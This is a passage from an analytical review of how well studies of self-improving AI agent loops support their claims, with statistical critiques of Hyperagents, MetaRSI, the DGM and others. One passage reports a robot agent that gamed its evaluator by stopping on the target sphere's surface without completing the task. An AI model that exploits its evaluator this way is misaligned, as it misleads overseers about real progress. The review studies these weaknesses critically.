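|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 90% |
| Scores on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| Comparison with another method at equal budget | 37% |
| Results beyond the development tasks from two or more full runs | 22% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% |
| One run, or no statement of how many | 73% |

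With only two runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.33, so even some of the 22% have too few runs to show a significant difference between arms.

Claims that gains build up over rounds have somewhat better support. Of the 45 studies that make this claim, 27 scored successive rounds or checkpoints on tasks other than the development tasks.

### How far to trust the census

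A language model did most of the coding. It read each paper, proposed a value for each of 30 items and cited the passage behind it. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's values. The two disagreed on 177 values, and a third reader, who did not know which codes were the model's, sided with the human on 174 of them. The model's codes matched the final ones for 81% of the values in the sample.

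The census uses the corrected codes for the sampled studies. For the other 85 of the 114 studies, the model recoded the difficult items using clearer rules, but humans did not check most of the individual codes.

The errors seem to make the field's experiments look more rigorous than they are. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in the human-checked sample, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection, compared with 60% in the full census. Results from two or more runs were available for 14%, compared with 22% in the census. The 14% represents only three studies, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 33%, so the exact share is uncertain, but reruns are clearly uncommon.

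The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase. To check for this, Chen and colleagues coded 20 established works that another survey had picked as representative, and 25% of them had results from two or more runs.

### What happens to gains outside the search

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers report development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. In one robotics loop that ran for 123 rounds, the accepted changes had passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. The evaluator used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

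In a milder case, a loop for reading electrocardiograms cut the error rate on its feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven external benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, so performance kept improving, but by less each round. The winner's curse appeared in another project, where researchers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates and found that the first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of them.

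The Mendel Gödel Machine has one of the largest development gains. Liu and colleagues report that it raised a model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Chen and colleagues report that the agent evolved on 60 Polyglot tasks and gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks outside the search. These gains are smaller than the Polyglot gain but still large enough to matter to a user, and some of the difference may come from the change in task type.

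### The 26 claims of a better improver

Twenty-six of the 90 studies claim that the improver itself got better. A coder who had not seen the earlier codes classified the comparison in each.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver from the same start, at matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver from the same start, without a stated budget match | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
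| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison for 81% of the papers that both covered. They agreed less often on whether the budgets matched, so the first two rows are the least certain.

The proposed method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 comparisons, which is surprisingly consistent for small experiments. If every study had compared one run per arm, and the true effect were as large as *d* = 1, chance would reverse about a quarter of the results. The probability of at least 22 successes would then be only 1.5%.

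The effects may be larger than that, or the studies may have used more runs. But researchers whose comparison fails are also less likely to claim a better improver, so their studies are less likely to appear on the list. AIDE², whose ignition test was inconclusive, is not among the 26.

### Hyperagents with a frozen improver

Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times. In their main experiment, each run had 100 iterations and worked on two skills together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks with the 95% bootstrap interval, which for five runs is the range from worst to best.

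| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM, customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the free improver against the frozen one in both domains, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test needs paired data, but in the passage on their statistics they don't say how they paired the runs or whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. The runs have no natural pairing, because both arms start from the same agent. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. An exact one-sided test could give a p-value as low as 0.031, and a two-sided test using a normal approximation could give one of about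 0.04.

The conclusion still holds despite this problem. In both domains, every run with a free improver beat every run with a frozen one, so a rank test for two separate groups of five gives a p-value of 0.008.

The meaning of the difference is less clear, since the starting agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. That part could be large, because the accuracy figures in one run's notes imply that about half the papers had been accepted. An agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would therefore score about 0.5, while the best frozen run scored 0.13.

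The format problem probably held back the robotics results too. If an agent got no paper reviews right in its first few tasks, the search stopped testing it in both domains and gave it zero for the remaining tasks. The frozen arm therefore had less information about which robotics changes worked, so the paper-review and robotics results are not independent confirmations that a changing improver helps.

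The customised DGM is a stronger baseline because its developers had adapted its instructions to these tasks. Hyperagents had the higher median in both domains, but neither difference was significant. On Polyglot, where the DGM needed no adaptation, Hyperagents probably did slightly worse. The five Hyperagents runs ended between 30% and 38% on the search tasks, all below the 40.7% average that the DGM's developers reported over three runs.

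### A swap test inside the transfer experiment

Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved agents to the new domain of grading math olympiad solutions. They took one hyperagent from each of the five main runs, held each one's improver fixed for 50 iterations, and measured imp@50, the gain of the best new agent over the starting one. To find out which part mattered, they also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately.

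| Part transferred | imp@50 in each run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Comparing the first and third rows is a swap test, since both improvers start from the original task agent. Chen and colleagues did not count the transfer experiment as a swap test because the task agent and meta agent moved together. The version of the paper that includes the separate transfers is dated 3 November 2026, after the census closed.

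The later improvers gained 58 points more on average, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 65. They came from five independent runs, so the result does not depend on a single lucky agent, whereas the result of the AIDE² ignition test could have. The second and fourth rows repeat the comparison with transferred task agents and show a difference of 44 points. The interval is wider, about 15 to 72, because the original improver did well in one of the five runs.

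This is strong evidence of an improver gain, but from a very weak starting point. The original improver's only instruction was to modify any part of the codebase. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, while guessing among the four possible grades would score about 0.25. The later improvers did much better than guessing, but a sensible prompt with a correct format might have done so too.

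The budgets also match only in the number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues note that evolved agents could make more or fewer model calls in each iteration, up to a time limit, and suggest that future work compare methods at equal compute.

Starting a swap test from an agent that already gave valid answers would remove the format problem. The closest experiment to this started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader written by other researchers, and used a transferred improver. After 200 iterations, the best agent scored 0.700 on the test tasks, up from 0.670. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The grader improved slightly, but no arm used the original improver, so the experiment can't show whether the later improver was better.

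### The result closest to compounding

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether past self-improvement gives a later run a lasting advantage. They let the improvers change again and ran 200 iterations of math grading, starting from either the transferred hyperagents or the original one. The median was 0.640 for runs starting from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 for runs starting from the original, and the difference was not significant.

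They argue that the higher median is still meaningful because gains become harder near the top of the scale, but that doesn't make the measurement less noisy. The best and worst runs were 17 points apart in each arm, which suggests a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 95% interval for the difference between arms is then roughly −8 to 14 points. With five runs per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 94 runs per arm.

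The earlier results make compounding look even less likely here. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their improvers fixed, and 0.640 after 200 iterations with improvers free to change. By then, the original hyperagent had almost caught up. Better improvers made early progress much faster but barely changed the final scores.

The benchmark may have left too little room for improvement, since ProofAutoGrader already scores 0.670. Harder tasks could produce a different result.

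Zhang and colleagues also let the loop rewrite its own rule for choosing parents. Its median test score was 0.491 when it could rewrite the rule, 0.428 when it chose parents at random, and 0.532 when it used the hand-written rule. The differences were not significant, but there is no sign that the loop's own rule was better than the hand-written one.

### STOP and MetaRSI

The swap test predates most of these systems. In 2024, Zelikman and colleagues published STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), a program that improves other programs and itself. According to Chen and colleagues, STOP's developers gave the improver from each iteration the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. The self-improved version did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a gain in the improver can depend on the underlying model.

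STOP's design also includes a series of improvers tested from a common start, which is needed to detect compounding. RSIFlow, one of the three studies without a stated budget match, did the same by testing the improvers from five successive rounds on the same initial agent.

MetaRSI reports the clearest recent swap test, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Tan and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for every role in its own improvement, so the gains could not have come from a stronger model.

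Their main results table gives only means over five seeds, so the table below shows how strong the evidence for the 2.3-point difference would be at different levels of spread between runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | 95% interval for the difference | Power to detect 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 to 3.8 | 89% |
| 2 points | −0.6 to 5.2 | 36% |
| 4 points | −3.5 to 8.1 | 13% |

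The first row is probably optimistic. The score averages four benchmarks, two of which have fewer than 100 tasks. Evaluation noise alone could contribute a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, and any differences between the agents that separate runs produce would add to that. The gain is plausible, but publishing the ten individual scores would show how well the data support it.

The choice of grader also affects the results of swap tests. In MASS, another of the four studies with a matched budget, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Chen and colleagues note that scores from language-model judges rose, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. A biased judge can make a later improver look better even if the comparison is otherwise well designed.

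### Does the loop beat simpler search?

Some of a loop's gains could come from spending more compute. Of the studies in the census, 87% include some comparison, but only 37% include one at equal budget. In the equal-token experiments by Oved and colleagues, described earlier, evolutionary search usually beat independent sampling by 5% or less, which is a reason for caution.

MetaRSI's results are more encouraging. The system uses a learned scheduler to choose whether to work next on its training data, scaffold or weights. Tan and colleagues gave several alternatives the same budget and measured the average gain on four benchmarks.

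| Method at equal budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Random order of the three operations | 4.5 |
| Scaffold edits only | 6.6 |
| Order fixed by hand | 7.3 |
| Simple router that does not learn between terms | 7.3 |
| Full MetaRSI | 10.9 |

Choosing the order at random did worse than editing the scaffold alone, so a good schedule seems to matter. Five seeds would be enough to reliably detect the 3.6-point lead over the fixed order if the standard deviation between runs were below about 1.8 points.

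A result from November 2026 raises the separate question of how much the loops gain from scoring their candidates at all. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe ELITE, a loop that never runs its candidates on benchmark tasks. In each generation, it writes several separate improvements to the same parent, inspects the code, and combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent works.

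| System | Score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% |
| DGM | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% |

ELITE's final score was within two tasks of the scores of both systems that select agents by score, and its evolution took about a ninth as long as the DGM's. Its search did not use scores, so it could not have favoured agents that scored well by luck. The simulations by He, described earlier, showed that selection among undirected edits could produce a curve like the DGM's. ELITE had no such selection, so its edits must have helped on average.

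That makes the product gain more convincing but provides little evidence about recursion. A language model that can already build a good coding agent could write these improvements without getting any better at writing them.

### Grades for the main systems

The table grades the evidence for each of the five claims, taking into account both the comparison and the number of runs.

| Claim | Hyperagents | MetaRSI | AIDE² |
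|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | Strong, but partly due to output format | Strong | Strong |
| Accumulation | Weak: held-out tests only for the best agents | Good: sealed tests after each term | Moderate: clear up to the middle of the run |
| Repeatability | Good: gains in all five runs | Moderate: five seeds, but only means in the main results | Weak: held-out tests from one run |
| Improver gain | Strong from a very weak starting agent | Moderate: 2.3 points, uncertain spread | Inconclusive |
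| Compounding | None: a 3-point difference within the noise | None: the improver's extra gain shrank by term 5 | None |

The original DGM provides good evidence of a better product and some evidence of repeatability on Polyglot, but its frozen-improver control does not establish that the improver itself got better. ELITE supports only the claim of a better product.

None of these systems has good evidence of compounding. For most of them, nobody ran the necessary test. MetaRSI and Hyperagents came closer, but the gains levelled off in both.

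### The price of more runs

Chen and colleagues give cost as one reason there are few reruns, since each run may involve training models or evaluating many agents. That is a fair reason for AIDE² and for the DGM on SWE-bench, which costs $22,000 per run.

Cost is much less of an obstacle for experiments like Hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations use about 33 million tokens for self-modification, and that grading 100 olympiad solutions takes 0.11 million. By those figures, one 50-iteration swap-test run uses about 22 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each run would cost $110, and 20 runs in each of two arms would cost about $4,400.

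The 200-iteration comparison would use about 88 million tokens per run. Running it 94 times per arm to look for a 3-point advantage would cost about $83,000 at the same price, less than the cost of four DGM runs on SWE-bench. A laboratory might reasonably decide that looking for such a small advantage isn't worth the money, but without those runs it could not treat a 3-point advantage as a sign of compounding.

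The researchers' caveats are mostly consistent with the grades above. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Chen and colleagues recommend that laboratories that can't afford to rerun a loop limit their claims to the one run they observed.
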